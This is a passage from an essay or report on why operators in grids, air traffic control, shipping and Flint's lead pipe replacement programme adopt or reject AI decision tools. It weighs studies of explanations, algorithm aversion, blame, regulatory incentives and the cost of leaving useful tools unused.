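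Alrich's demand for complete certainty would also rule out circuit breakers, which sometimes fail to open, and experienced operators, who sometimes switch the wrong line. Companies rely on both because the expected benefit is greater than the expected loss, and the decision rule applies the same test to an AI tool. A tool with a small chance of taking a disastrous action may fail that test, but the company has to estimate the chance and the damage to find out.

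But judging a tool in advance works only if operators use it in conditions similar enough to those in which engineers judged it.

### How air traffic controllers judge their tools

The claim that people can't judge a tool's advice without seeing how the tool produced it is partly about how skilled people work, so researchers can test it by watching them. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, describe the first results of a long study of British air traffic control. They observed controllers in two operations rooms and trainees in simulators, and held discussions averaging an hour with 12 controllers and with instructors at a national training college.

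Some of the controllers' tools predict which aircraft will come too close to each other. The predictions are far from perfect, but the controllers still found such tools useful because they had learned when to doubt them. One controller said at least half of the potential conflicts one tool showed "were never conflicts", and that the skill lay in "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another thought 90% of what a tool did was "spot on" and knew from experience where to be careful with the rest.

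Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, list what controllers use to decide this:

- They remember the unusual situations, or edge cases, in which a tool has misled them or a colleague.
- They compare its output with what their other tools show.
- They follow their training, which tells them never to base a decision on tools alone.
- They use a working idea of how the tool operates. For example, a tool may predict conflicts from the instructions that controllers have issued, and a controller who knows this can expect trouble if a pilot hasn't followed one.

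Three of these don't require seeing inside the tool. The fourth requires some understanding of how it works, but much less than reading the code would give. The study is therefore evidence against the claim that people must see how a tool produced each piece of advice, but it supports the weaker claim that knowing roughly how the tool works helps.

Controllers are unusually well placed to learn this way because they use the same tools on many aircraft every shift, soon find out whether a warning was real, and swap tips with colleagues who work the same shifts. A grid operator who uses a tool only during major storms might see it work twice a year and would never learn its edge cases. The British tools also only warn of conflicts and leave the controller to find a solution, so the findings may not apply to tools that recommend actions.

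MAHALO, a European research project, built a tool that recommended new headings for aircraft on converging courses. According to CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, an official EU summary, controllers were open to using the tool but reluctant to base decisions on its outputs without inspecting them first. Their reluctance does not necessarily support refusing tools whose workings cannot be inspected, because a controller can check whether a proposed heading keeps two aircraft apart without knowing how the software chose it.

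*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports MAHALO's main experiment, which involved 34 working controllers in Italy and Sweden. The researchers varied how much the tool revealed. Controllers saw the proposed heading alone, the heading with a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, or both with a written explanation. The researchers also varied whether the proposal resembled the controller's own past solutions, those of the whole group, or neither. Resemblance affected how much controllers accepted and agreed with the advice. When a proposal resembled neither, controllers responded better if it kept the aircraft about as far apart as they preferred. They were therefore judging the proposals at least partly by comparing them with what they would have done.

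Airline pilots gave similar answers in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of AI support for choosing an airport to divert to. Three pilots did want to know why the system made a certain recommendation, and four wanted to know how it weighted its criteria. But the researchers concluded that the pilots' main question was "How does the information fit my intention?" Five pilots valued being able to edit the criteria themselves.

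*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of inspection. Controllers watched two experimental AI agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew up from interviews with experts, while Falcon searches for the most efficient set of safe routes for all the aircraft together. A display showed which other aircraft each agent was taking into account and, for Falcon, the routes it planned.

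The display helped controllers find mistakes. They noticed that Hawk was treating one aircraft as a hazard because a faster one was behind it, although the gap was closing at only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". Without the display, they would have seen an unnecessary instruction and had to guess the reason. Procter and colleagues call such openness an essential foundation for trust. But openness could also reduce trust, because controllers who could follow an agent's decisions could see that it controlled traffic badly. Falcon's complete plans gave controllers more information than Hawk's display did, but one controller found it "a lot to interpret".

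### Whether a tool can earn a licence

Air traffic controllers routinely rely on colleagues' decisions without being able to inspect the reasoning behind them. Procter and Rouncefield found that controllers trust a new colleague partly because they trust the training and testing that qualified that person, which the researchers call institutional trust. A British controller must qualify separately for each sector of airspace and then work at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified. Even so, controllers are more formal and cautious with a newly qualified colleague, and take more shortcuts with someone whose habits they know.

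An AI tool could perhaps earn trust in the same way. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapted the five-month basic course that NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, gives its trainees, and used it to test AI agents. The agents' developers could practise on about 30 exercises. Instructors then watched each agent control three half-hour exercises that the developers had never seen, and graded it on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors.

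The researchers first checked whether instructors could grade a machine fairly. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, well above chance, and they graded the agents about as consistently as they graded the trainees.

Both agents failed in January 2025, when Hawk was unsatisfactory in all four areas and Falcon in three. By August, after its developers had changed its rules, Hawk passed in everything except safety. Neither agent had let two aircraft come closer than the legal minimum, so both would have received full marks if judged only on the number of violations. The instructors failed them because controllers must also arrange traffic so that aircraft would stay apart even if no further instructions came, and the agents didn't always do this.

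The instructors found this serious flaw by watching what the agents did, without reading their code. Hawk failed even though it is the kind of system that people can inspect. Inspection helped afterwards, because developers who could read Hawk's rules could see what to change. This supports Alrich's point that with an opaque model, a supplier may find it much harder to know whether it has fixed a fault or only hidden it.

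The comparison with a human licence has limits. Three half-hour exercises are enough for a trainee partly because examiners know what people are like. A trainee who handles them well is unlikely to stop recognising aircraft when the screen layout changes, but software can fail in ways that no person would. The exam also left out communication and what NATS calls human factors, such as how a trainee recovers from mistakes. If one controller has a blind spot, the colleague at the next desk may not share it, whereas the same software would make the same mistake in every sector that used it.

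Software also has advantages as a candidate for a licence. It can take thousands of exams without getting tired, and an identical copy will have the same abilities. But the software's abilities can change whenever the supplier changes the model, so a licence would have to cover one version, used for one job on one network, and lapse with each major update.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

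The argument for refusal also assumes that operators can't see how the tool works, and suppliers often respond by adding explanations. This helps only if people make better decisions with an explanation than with the answer alone.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested concept bottleneck models, whose explanations are part of how they work. These models first look for features that people can recognise, then calculate their answers from those features alone. A model that identifies sparrows might check for a striped chest, a white throat and four other features. If a user sees stripes that the model missed, they can correct that feature and the model recalculates its answer.

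In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, of which the model got eight right and two wrong. The researchers assigned people at random to one of four kinds of help, with these results:

| What people saw | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
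| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and the features | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and features they could correct | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answer. Also showing people the features raised accuracy by another two to four percentage points, which could be chance. The features did help with the emails that the model got wrong. People who saw the features but could not change them judged 68% of these emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

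Correcting the features helped some people, but about a third of those who could do it never tried. In the sparrow experiment, people who made corrections scored 86%, significantly better than the 79% scored by people who saw only the answer. They may just have been more careful, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, since leaving out the people who never tried made no difference with the emails. They suspect that the method works best when the task is hard and the features are easy to check. It is easier to see whether a bird has stripes than whether an email conveys "time pressure". Many features that matter on a grid, such as the load on a line, are also easy to check.

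In both experiments, people who used the corrections rated the model lower on one question about its ability than people who saw only its answers did, presumably because they had noticed its mistakes. A supplier that judged explanations by whether they increased trust might remove the feature that helped people most.

Other explanations have helped less. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly by themselves, 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. People underused the system even with explanations. The researchers had told them it was typically about 76% accurate, so most would probably have done much better by copying its answers.

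Explanations can also increase reliance without improving judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. Such explanations would benefit operators who reject too much good advice, but would not help them recognise bad advice.

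### Explanations that persuade without being true

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output. Suppose a tool recommends that a wind farm produce less, and explains that a nearby line is close to its limit. The operator checks the line, finds that it is, and accepts. In fact the tool has learned from past data that operators usually make this cut at six in the evening, and it would have recommended the same cut even if the line were at half its limit. The explanation is true, but it isn't why the tool made the recommendation. The operator now trusts the tool because it seems to respond to the load on the line, and will be badly misled on an evening when demand is unusual.

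An engineer could expose this by giving the tool the same data with a lower load on the line. If the recommendation stays the same, the explanation is unfaithful. In a concept bottleneck model, the last step is faithful by design, because the model calculates its answer from the features it displays. But the neural network that first detects whether the chest is striped is as hard to follow as any other.

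Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made decisions using an AI system's predictions, and some also saw explanations that a language model had written to be more or less persuasive. People who saw only the predictions relied on the correct ones more than on the wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on both, sometimes more on the wrong ones, so average accuracy did not improve. Swidey has the same worry about audits, and warns utilities not to accept explanations a tool generates afterwards in place of a record made at the time.

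A reliable statement of confidence may be more useful than an explanation. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people received advice from one of five AI systems. Alone, they were right about 55% of the time. Four of the systems were equally accurate, at 66%, but differed in how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. After seeing the advice, people with these four systems were right between 67% and 78% of the time, and they did better when the system's confidence was more informative. They did not need to see how the system reached its answers. One of Knuckey's interviewees complained that when a tool for searching company documents is wrong, "you don't know when". Informative confidence would answer much of that complaint, even if the tool could not be inspected.

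### An open tool and a sealed tool in a storm

Suppose a grid company can choose between two tools that recommend ways to relieve overloaded lines (the numbers are invented). The open tool shows its reasoning faithfully and is right 90% of the time. The sealed tool shows only its recommendation and is right 97% of the time. Both figures come from tests in ordinary weather.

Refusing the sealed tool in ordinary weather would be underuse. Over 1,000 ordinary decisions, it makes 30 errors and the open tool makes 100. To do better with the open tool, operators would have to catch more than 70 of its errors without rejecting any good recommendations. If they catch 40, which is about the share of wrong advice that people overrode in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 60 errors remain, twice as many as with the sealed tool. Even this comparison favors the open tool, because it assumes that operators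 catch none of the sealed tool's errors. They could catch some by running its recommendations through a simulator, which doesn't require knowing how the tool arrived at them.

Then a storm arrives that is unlike any on record. The sealed tool's 97% accuracy and the open tool's 90% were measured in different conditions, so nobody knows how accurate either tool is now. Suppose both are right only 60% of the time, so that each makes 40 errors in 100 decisions. The open tool's reasoning shows that it expects power from wind farms that have shut down because the wind is too strong. Operators who notice this catch 30 of its errors, leaving 10. They can't tell the sealed tool's errors from its good recommendations, so all 40 remain.

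The sealed tool avoids 30 errors in every 1,000 ordinary decisions and adds 30 in every 100 storm decisions. If every error does the same harm, the sealed tool is the better choice unless more than one decision in eleven is made in such a storm. But if an error in a storm does 100 times as much harm, because it could black out a city, the open tool becomes the better choice once about one decision in a thousand is made in one. These results depend heavily on the guess that operators catch 30 errors. In a real storm they might have no time to read the open tool's reasoning, and then it would lose most of its advantage.

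The company could use the sealed tool on ordinary days and switch to the open tool, or to manual operation, when conditions go beyond those in which engineers tested the sealed one. Forecasters usually see a record storm coming, but other changes are harder to spot. New data centres can gradually alter the pattern of demand, and an attacker can feed a tool false readings that look normal. Engineers can add an alarm for any reading outside the tested range, but it won't sound for ordinary readings in a new combination. If operators have no good way to recognise untested conditions, and no simulator or other means of checking each recommendation, they have a sound reason to refuse the sealed tool, even though it is right 97% of the time in tests.

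## Workload, blame and other reasons a tool goes unused

A tool that passes every test can still go unused, and distrust is only one of several causes that look the same from outside. Burri, the Dominion Energy engineer, names three obstacles that keep power companies from moving beyond trials: data scattered across departments, old control systems, and staff who are used to manual control and distrust machine recommendations. Only the last is about trust. The list reflects one engineer's experience, and no one has reliably measured how often distrust is the main cause in control rooms.

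The remedy depends on why the tool goes unused. Good test results may win over an operator who doubts its accuracy, but they won't help one who has no time to open it.

### Extra work and poor fit

It takes time to open a tool, read its advice and check it, and that time is part of c, the term in the decision rule that counts against using the tool. If understanding the advice takes longer than solving the problem by hand, an operator may sensibly ignore it even when it is right.

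*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of ACAT, an experimental neural network that recommends how to prepare a grid for the loss of a line or transformer. In a replica control room at a US government laboratory, one pilot participant worked through seven simulated problems with and without the tool. The participant reported that interpreting ACAT's advice took longer than carrying out a solution without it. One reason was that ACAT identified places by their numbers in the computer model, while operators know substations by name. The participant had to translate each recommendation before using it, and the operations manual allowed only 15 minutes to correct the most serious problems.

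The participant was slower with ACAT in four of the seven problems. One of those four took almost twice as long, although the participant had seen it before. The solution with ACAT required only about half as much intervention on the grid, but practice may explain some of that improvement.

The participant also distrusted ACAT. In five of the seven problems, their average trust in it was between 1.7 and 2.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written procedures. Some of this distrust was deserved. ACAT often recommended cutting off customers' power, which operators treat as a last resort, and the participant solved every problem without doing so. This was one person's experience with an early prototype, so it shows that these obstacles can occur together but not how common each one is.

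To find out whether people avoid a tool because it adds work or because they doubt its accuracy, engineers could replace its numbers with substation names and change nothing else. If people then used the tool more, extra work was part of the problem. A company could also look at when people use the tool. Someone who lacks time will skip it in busy hours and open it in quiet ones, while someone who thinks it is inaccurate has little reason to open it at any hour.

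Tools may also go unused because they fit poorly with existing systems. Burri writes that many power companies run control systems designed decades ago, which can't handle the fast streams of data that newer tools need. Companies also buy tools without changing the work around them. A demand forecast is useless if it arrives an hour after the meeting that sets the maintenance schedule. In Burri's account, a Turkish power company benefited from a better forecasting model partly because managers brought its forecasts into planning meetings and changed maintenance schedules to match.

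A company can tell poor fit from distrust by checking how often staff acted on the tool's output when it was usable and reached the right person in time. If they did so most of the time, the company should fix how the tool connects to their work before trying to persuade anyone to trust it.

### Blame, jobs and skill

An operator may trust a tool and still avoid it because they expect more blame for a mistake made with it. Suppose a control-room operator believes that following a tool leads to a bad outcome in 2 decisions out of 100, and that following the customary procedure leads to a bad outcome in 4 (the numbers are invented). The tool is better for the grid, but suppose managers blame people three times as harshly for a bad outcome if they followed the tool. If each bad outcome under the procedure brings one unit of blame, then over 100 decisions the operator can expect six units from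 following the tool and four from following the procedure. With these error rates, the tool is worse for the operator whenever following it more than doubles the blame for a bad outcome.

There is some evidence that people think less of professionals who use automated advice. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn) cites a study in which patients gave doctors lower ratings if they seemed to use an automated decision aid. Accident investigators may judge differently from patients, though, and an inquiry into a blackout might just as easily blame an operator who ignored a correct warning.

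A company could test whether fear of blame discourages operators from using a tool by promising in writing not to discipline anyone who follows an approved tool within its procedures. If operators then used the tool more without changing their estimates of its accuracy, fear of blame had been discouraging them.

People who expect a tool to replace them have a reason to hope it fails. Evidence that the tool is accurate should reassure people who distrust it but alarm those who fear for their jobs. A company that publishes excellent test results and meets more resistance should suspect that people fear for their jobs, and could see whether a job guarantee helps. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, offers a weak hint that jobs matter. Where people preferred AI to humans, the preference was stronger in countries with low unemployment, but those countries differ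 from others in many ways besides their job markets.

People may trust the tool on every decision but still worry that operators will lose skill by relying on it over time. They should therefore be more willing to give it to experienced staff than to trainees, and might accept it if operators had to make their own choice before seeing the tool's.

### Rules that reward capital spending

Control-room operators' distrust can't explain why a company never buys a tool. In much of the United States, regulators let privately owned power companies earn a return on the money they invest in equipment. The companies can usually recover their running costs from customers too, but without earning a return on them.

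Suppose a company can relieve an overloaded line by building a second one for $100 million or using software that costs $2 million a year (the numbers are invented). If the regulator allows a return of 7%, the new line brings in about $7 million in its first year for lenders and shareholders, on top of its cost. The software brings in only enough to cover its cost. Shareholders gain from the line if the allowed return is higher than what the company pays to raise the money. Customers would be better off with the software, and the company's engineers may have no doubts about it.

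Changing the accounting while keeping the software the same would separate this cause from distrust. If a company turns down a yearly subscription but buys the same program once the regulator lets it count as an investment, the company did not refuse out of distrust. If the accounting matters, publicly owned power companies should also be more willing to choose the software, because they have no shareholders to reward.

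### Why companies prefer to go second

Companies also hold back because they expect to learn from each other. In *Why can't utilities innovate?* (2026), the energy journalist David Roberts says that every utility wants to be "the third in line" to try a new grid technology. American utilities spend about 0.2% of their revenue on research and development, less than any other major sector, although their regulators' association recommended 1% in 1992.

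The first company to use a tool pays to connect it, find its faults and write new procedures. Other companies can then use what the first one learned. Suppose ten similar companies are considering a tool that has a 70% chance of working and would be worth $5 million to each if it does (these numbers are also invented). The first company must spend $3 million to find out whether the tool works. Each later company spends $1 million, and only if the tool worked for the first.

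A company that goes first gains $0.5 million on average, since 70% of $5 million is $3.5 million and the trial costs $3 million. A company that goes later gains $2.8 million on average, ignoring any savings lost during the wait. Each company therefore prefers to wait, even though going first would be profitable. If all ten wait, nobody produces the evidence, and together they forgo an expected $25.7 million.

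In an August 2026 conversation with Roberts, Quinn Nakayama, who runs innovation at the Californian power company PG&E, proposed paying someone to go first. In the example, a payment of $2.3 million would make the first company as well off as the others. If the other nine split the cost, each would pay about $260,000 and still have a large net gain.

Each company would rather let the others contribute, so a regulator or an industry body might have to collect the money. The contributors also gain nothing from the payment unless the first company publishes its results, including the failures. Roberts and his guests also discussed a "kingmaker problem", presumably the risk that whoever hands out the money ends up choosing which supplier succeeds.

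A company that is only waiting for evidence should adopt the tool soon after a similar company reports good results, and should be willing to try it first if paid fairly. A company that does neither probably has another reason for holding back.

### Losing confidence after a mistake

Distrust may still be common. The best-known experiments on it are in *Algorithm Aversion*, where Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people abandon a forecasting model after seeing it make mistakes. The five experiments involved 2,367 people in total.

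In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory used application data to predict how well business students had done on their course. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results. Another made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results. A third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the accuracy of their own next ten forecasts or the model's.

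People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's across the experiments that used this task, and 90% to 97% larger in another task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen both the model's forecasts and the human ones, although 83% of them had seen the model do better overall. Seeing human mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

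People who expected the model to be nearly perfect could reasonably lose some confidence in it, but switching to something worse was a mistake. In the first experiment, the model's forecasts would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own.

The students who looked for hidden soldiers in the experiments by Dzindolet and her colleagues reacted differently. They became more willing to rely on the detector after feedback showed that it had outperformed them. Initial expectations may explain the difference. Most of Dietvorst's participants chose the model when they knew nothing about its record, so learning of its mistakes could only disappoint them. The students began with a strong preference for their own answers, so feedback had more room to raise their opinion of the detector. An operating company should therefore find out what staff expect of a tool before showing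 them its record.

### Letting people change the output

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can adjust its forecasts. Participants predicted high-school students' results on a mathematics test, as a percentile from 0 to 100, and could choose to use a model they all knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers varied only how far people who chose the model could change its forecasts.

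| Changes allowed | Chose the model, laboratory | Chose the model, online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Any change, to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |

A little control over the forecasts worked about as well as a lot. People who could change forecasts by up to 2 percentiles moved them by only 1.3 on average, a small change for a model that is typically off by 17.5. Groups with some control made smaller errors than the group with none, because more of them used the model. In another experiment, people who could adjust the model were more likely to believe it was better at forecasting than they were, and more likely to choose it again.

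Everyone had the same information about the model's accuracy, so doubts about accuracy alone can't explain the difference. People seem to have wanted a chance to step in when a forecast looked wrong.

Limiting how far operators can change a tool's forecast also limits the harm their changes can do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tool's demand forecast is wrong by 100 MW on average and an operator's own forecast by 150 MW. If the operator can change the tool's forecast by at most 10 MW, the average error can't exceed 110 MW, even if every change is in the wrong direction.

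This is harder to arrange for tools that recommend actions, because an action such as opening a circuit breaker can't be adjusted by a few percent. A designer could instead offer several safe options, or let operators change how the tool weighs cost against spare capacity. Some of the airline pilots who tried a tool for choosing a diversion airport wanted that kind of control. But no experiment has yet shown that such control has the same effect on grid operators as it had on people predicting test scores.

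### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from other people. On average, people moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from people. At those rates, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved to 152 with the algorithm's advice and 149 with other people's.

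In another of their experiments, 88% of people chose to have their pay depend on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, but only 66% chose the algorithm over their own estimate. Apparent distrust of machines may therefore be partly overconfidence in one's own judgment. To tell the two apart, researchers have to test whether people also reject the same advice when it comes from a human.

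The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues tested people who had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst's participants also tended to favour the model before they saw its record. Control-room operators are rarely in that position for long, because they will soon see a tool they use every day make a mistake.

Reviews that combine many experiments also find that whether people prefer AI or humans depends on the situation. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not need to be tailored to an individual. MIT Sloan gives the example of predicting a product's sales. This preference was 0.27 standard deviations, usually considered small. Otherwise, people preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations, usually considered medium. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined experiments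 on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21, which varied with the setting and how researchers had studied it.

Relieving an overloaded line doesn't require tailoring the solution to an individual, so on this account operators should prefer AI if they think it is more capable than people. A grid operator with twenty years' experience may think it isn't, and that may be correct.

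### From students to licensed professionals

Logg and colleagues also compared 70 people who worked in American national security with 301 members of the public. Both groups guessed the weight of the person in the photograph and made three forecasts about business and world events. The professionals relied little on advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

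This looks more like overconfidence in their own judgement than distrust of machines. If infrastructure operators behave the same way, a company would gain little by making its software seem more human. However, the accuracy result is based on only three events, and the advice was badly wrong for one of them, giving a 12% chance to an event that happened.

Dietvorst's findings may also apply less well to professionals because his participants had to choose between a person and the model before seeing the forecasts that would decide their pay. An operator can usually look at each recommendation before accepting or rejecting it. The British air traffic controllers whom Procter and Rouncefield studied kept using imperfect tools because they had learned which mistakes to expect, something Dietvorst's students could hardly do in 15 forecasts.

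Professionals may also be more reluctant than students to use a tool, because they are accountable for the result and because their own judgement is often good enough that preferring it isn't a mistake.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

An experiment with air traffic controllers came closer to separating distrust of a source from dislike of its advice. Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin, Clark Borst and their colleagues recorded how controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft in a simulator. They later gave the same controllers the same conflicts, along with a tool that appeared to work out solutions by itself. The largest trial involved 16 Irish controllers, according to Leonardo Times. Without the controllers knowing, half the tool's suggestions were replays of their own earlier solutions, and the other half came from a colleague who had solved the conflict in a different but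 workable way.

TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a summary of the follow-up project, reports that air traffic controllers accepted 195 of the 256 replays of their own solutions, or 76%, and rejected the other 61. They accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues' and responded to their own faster.

All the suggestions appeared to come from the same machine, so controllers must have preferred one kind to the other because of its content, not because of distrust of machines. Distrust of the source could explain at most the 24% of replays that controllers rejected, and probably fewer, because controllers might have changed their minds since the recording or might dislike advice from anyone.

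Westin and colleagues had 14 Swedish air traffic controllers solve the same conflict four times. Ten were consistent every time in at least one respect, such as which aircraft they redirected or which way they turned it, but only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Many controllers might therefore have rejected one of their own earlier solutions simply because they now preferred another.

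The researchers also gave advice to five experienced controllers, saying it came from a controller in one session and from a machine in another. In questionnaires, the controllers viewed the human source more favourably. This is consistent with some distrust of machines, but the group was very small and the researchers lost part of one person's data. Matching the advice to each controller's style had only a small effect in this study, so the Irish result may depend on the setting.

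A larger version of this experiment could settle the question. Suppose controllers rejected 20% (an invented figure) of their own old solutions when they thought a colleague had suggested them, and 24% when they thought a machine had. Distrust of machines would then explain only four of the 24 percentage points, and a supplier wanting more acceptance would do better to improve the advice.

### What ship's officers worry about

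Ship's officers also have to decide quickly whether to follow a machine's advice. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of seafarers and nautical students about an AI assistant for avoiding collisions. Jirak and colleagues recruited participants through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and ran the survey from December 2025 to April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened it, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch.

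The respondents tended to disagree that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, and were neutral about whether it deserved their confidence. Older and more experienced respondents did not trust it significantly less, but the groups were too small to rule out a difference.

Most respondents said the assistant had not changed what they intended to do. This doesn't show underuse, because the assistant's advice was always correct and respondents had generally judged the situations correctly themselves, so they had little to change. Their answers are a poor guide to what they would do on a ship's bridge at night, because they saw only still images of a mock assistant. People who dislike such tools may also have been less likely to finish the survey.

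Their written comments better explain why they might refuse a real assistant. Some reasonably worried that faulty sensors or false GPS signals would lead it to give bad advice. Others feared distraction and more alarms. Several were concerned about their colleagues. One wrote that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself", and another that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic. A captain with these concerns might keep a tool off the bridge because the crew would trust it too much.

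## What is lost when a useful tool is not used

Whatever keeps a tool out of use, the loss is usually smaller than the saving its supplier advertises. The forgone benefit is the net gain the tool would have brought:

forgone benefit = result with the tool − result of what the operator did instead − cost of adopting and supervising the tool

Suppose a supplier tells a grid company that its switching software will save $10 million a year compared with paying power stations to adjust their output every time a line is overloaded (the numbers are invented). The company's engineers already save $5 million of that by finding some switching solutions by hand. Control-room operators would also reject or miss some of the software's proposals, so in practice it would save $8 million. Licences, integration and staff time would cost $1 million. By not using the software, the company therefore forgoes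 $2 million a year ($8 million minus $5 million minus $1 million), a fifth of the advertised figure.

An estimate of what is lost when a tool goes unused often depends most on what the operator would have done without it. According to the City of Detroit's *Detroit's lead service line replacement program to use cost-efficient location technology*, the city expected to save $165 million by using a model to predict which of its water pipes contain lead. The saving could be that large if Detroit would otherwise have dug up every pipe it had no record of, but it would be much smaller if the city could have made good guesses from the age of each house.

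Some savings only postpone costs, as happened in Flint, Michigan. The city used a model, dropped it, and later started using it again. The effect of dropping it is unusually easy to study because crews recorded what they found at each address.

### How the Flint model worked

In April 2014 Flint began taking its drinking water from the Flint River to save money, but did not treat it to prevent corrosion. The water damaged the service lines, which connect homes to the water mains, and lead leached into the supply. The city returned to its old source after 18 months. In 2016 it began replacing service lines made of lead or galvanised steel, although nobody knew which homes had them.

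The city's records consisted of more than 100,000 index cards and some hand-marked maps. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) compared these records with pipes that people had since checked. Of 1,489 homes recorded as having copper pipes, only 1,115 had copper along the whole line.

The first digs were misleading too, because officials had picked homes that seemed likely to be at risk. Crews found hazardous pipes at 33 of the first 36 homes and lead at 165 of the next 171. A model trained only on those homes would have predicted lead almost everywhere. The researchers, most of them at the University of Michigan, therefore asked the city to check a wider range of homes with a hydrovac, a truck that loosens soil with a jet of water and sucks it out. The truck exposes a small part of the pipe for as little as $250, while a full excavation costs thousands.

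The method then repeated four steps:

1. A machine-learning program estimated the probability that each home had a hazardous pipe. It used property records, the old cards and maps, water tests and the results of earlier digs. A further calculation adjusted for differences between neighbourhoods, relying more on the city-wide average where crews had dug little.
2. The researchers chose homes for cheap inspection, favouring those whose results would teach the model most.
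3. Replacement crews went to the homes with the highest probabilities.
4. The results went back into the model.

A home's age, value and location were the most useful information. Abernethy and colleagues tested the program on homes they had left out of its training, and it ranked a hazardous home above a safe one about 94% of the time.

In 2017 crews checked 8,833 homes and replaced pipes at 6,228 of them, a hit rate of 70%. The model was only part of the reason, because Michael McDaniel, the retired general who ran the programme, had already chosen areas with older houses and bad water tests, and given priority to young children and old people. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019) reports that McDaniel's team generally followed the model. But Abernethy and colleagues write that the model had less influence on which pipes crews replaced than on which they inspected,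 because replacement was politically and logistically harder.

They also simulated what would have happened if crews had followed their method fully. The share of replacement visits that found a hazardous pipe would have risen from 81% to 98%, and the cost of each replacement would have fallen by about $620, or $11 million over 18,000 replacements. This is a better comparison than those behind most advertised savings, because it starts from what the city actually did. But the simulation left out the time crews spend moving between scattered homes and the political pressures that had kept officials from following the model.

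### The year without the model

In late December 2017 the city hired AECOM, a large engineering firm, on a $5 million contract to speed up the work. McDaniel's contract had ended in October, so the two teams never overlapped. Eric Schwartz, one of the model's developers, sent AECOM's project manager, Alan Wong, five emails between January and May 2018 and got no reply. Wong said the firm had received only a "heat map" of the city, while Schwartz said the researchers had offered a probability for every address.

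Mayor Karen Weaver asked AECOM to work in every ward. Wong said the administration did not want to have to tell a councillor why nothing was happening in their district. AECOM therefore drew up ten zones across the city and at first assigned 600 addresses in each, although the lead was concentrated in a few older areas. Midway through the year, crews found that some small hydrovac holes had missed lead sections in pipes that looked like copper. Weaver then ordered full excavations and told crews to dig at every house in the areas they chose, instead of skipping houses unlikely to have lead.

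By mid-December crews had checked 10,531 properties and found 1,567 hazardous pipes, a hit rate of 15%. Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, compared these results with predictions the model had made before the year began. These were the five voting precincts where crews dug most:

| Precinct | Digs in 2018 | Predicted hit rate | Actual hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 417 | 14% | 0% |
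| 10 | 346 | 20% | 3% |
| 48 | 318 | 35% | 35% |
| 22 | 267 | 5% | 0% |
| 9 | 217 | 23% | 5% |

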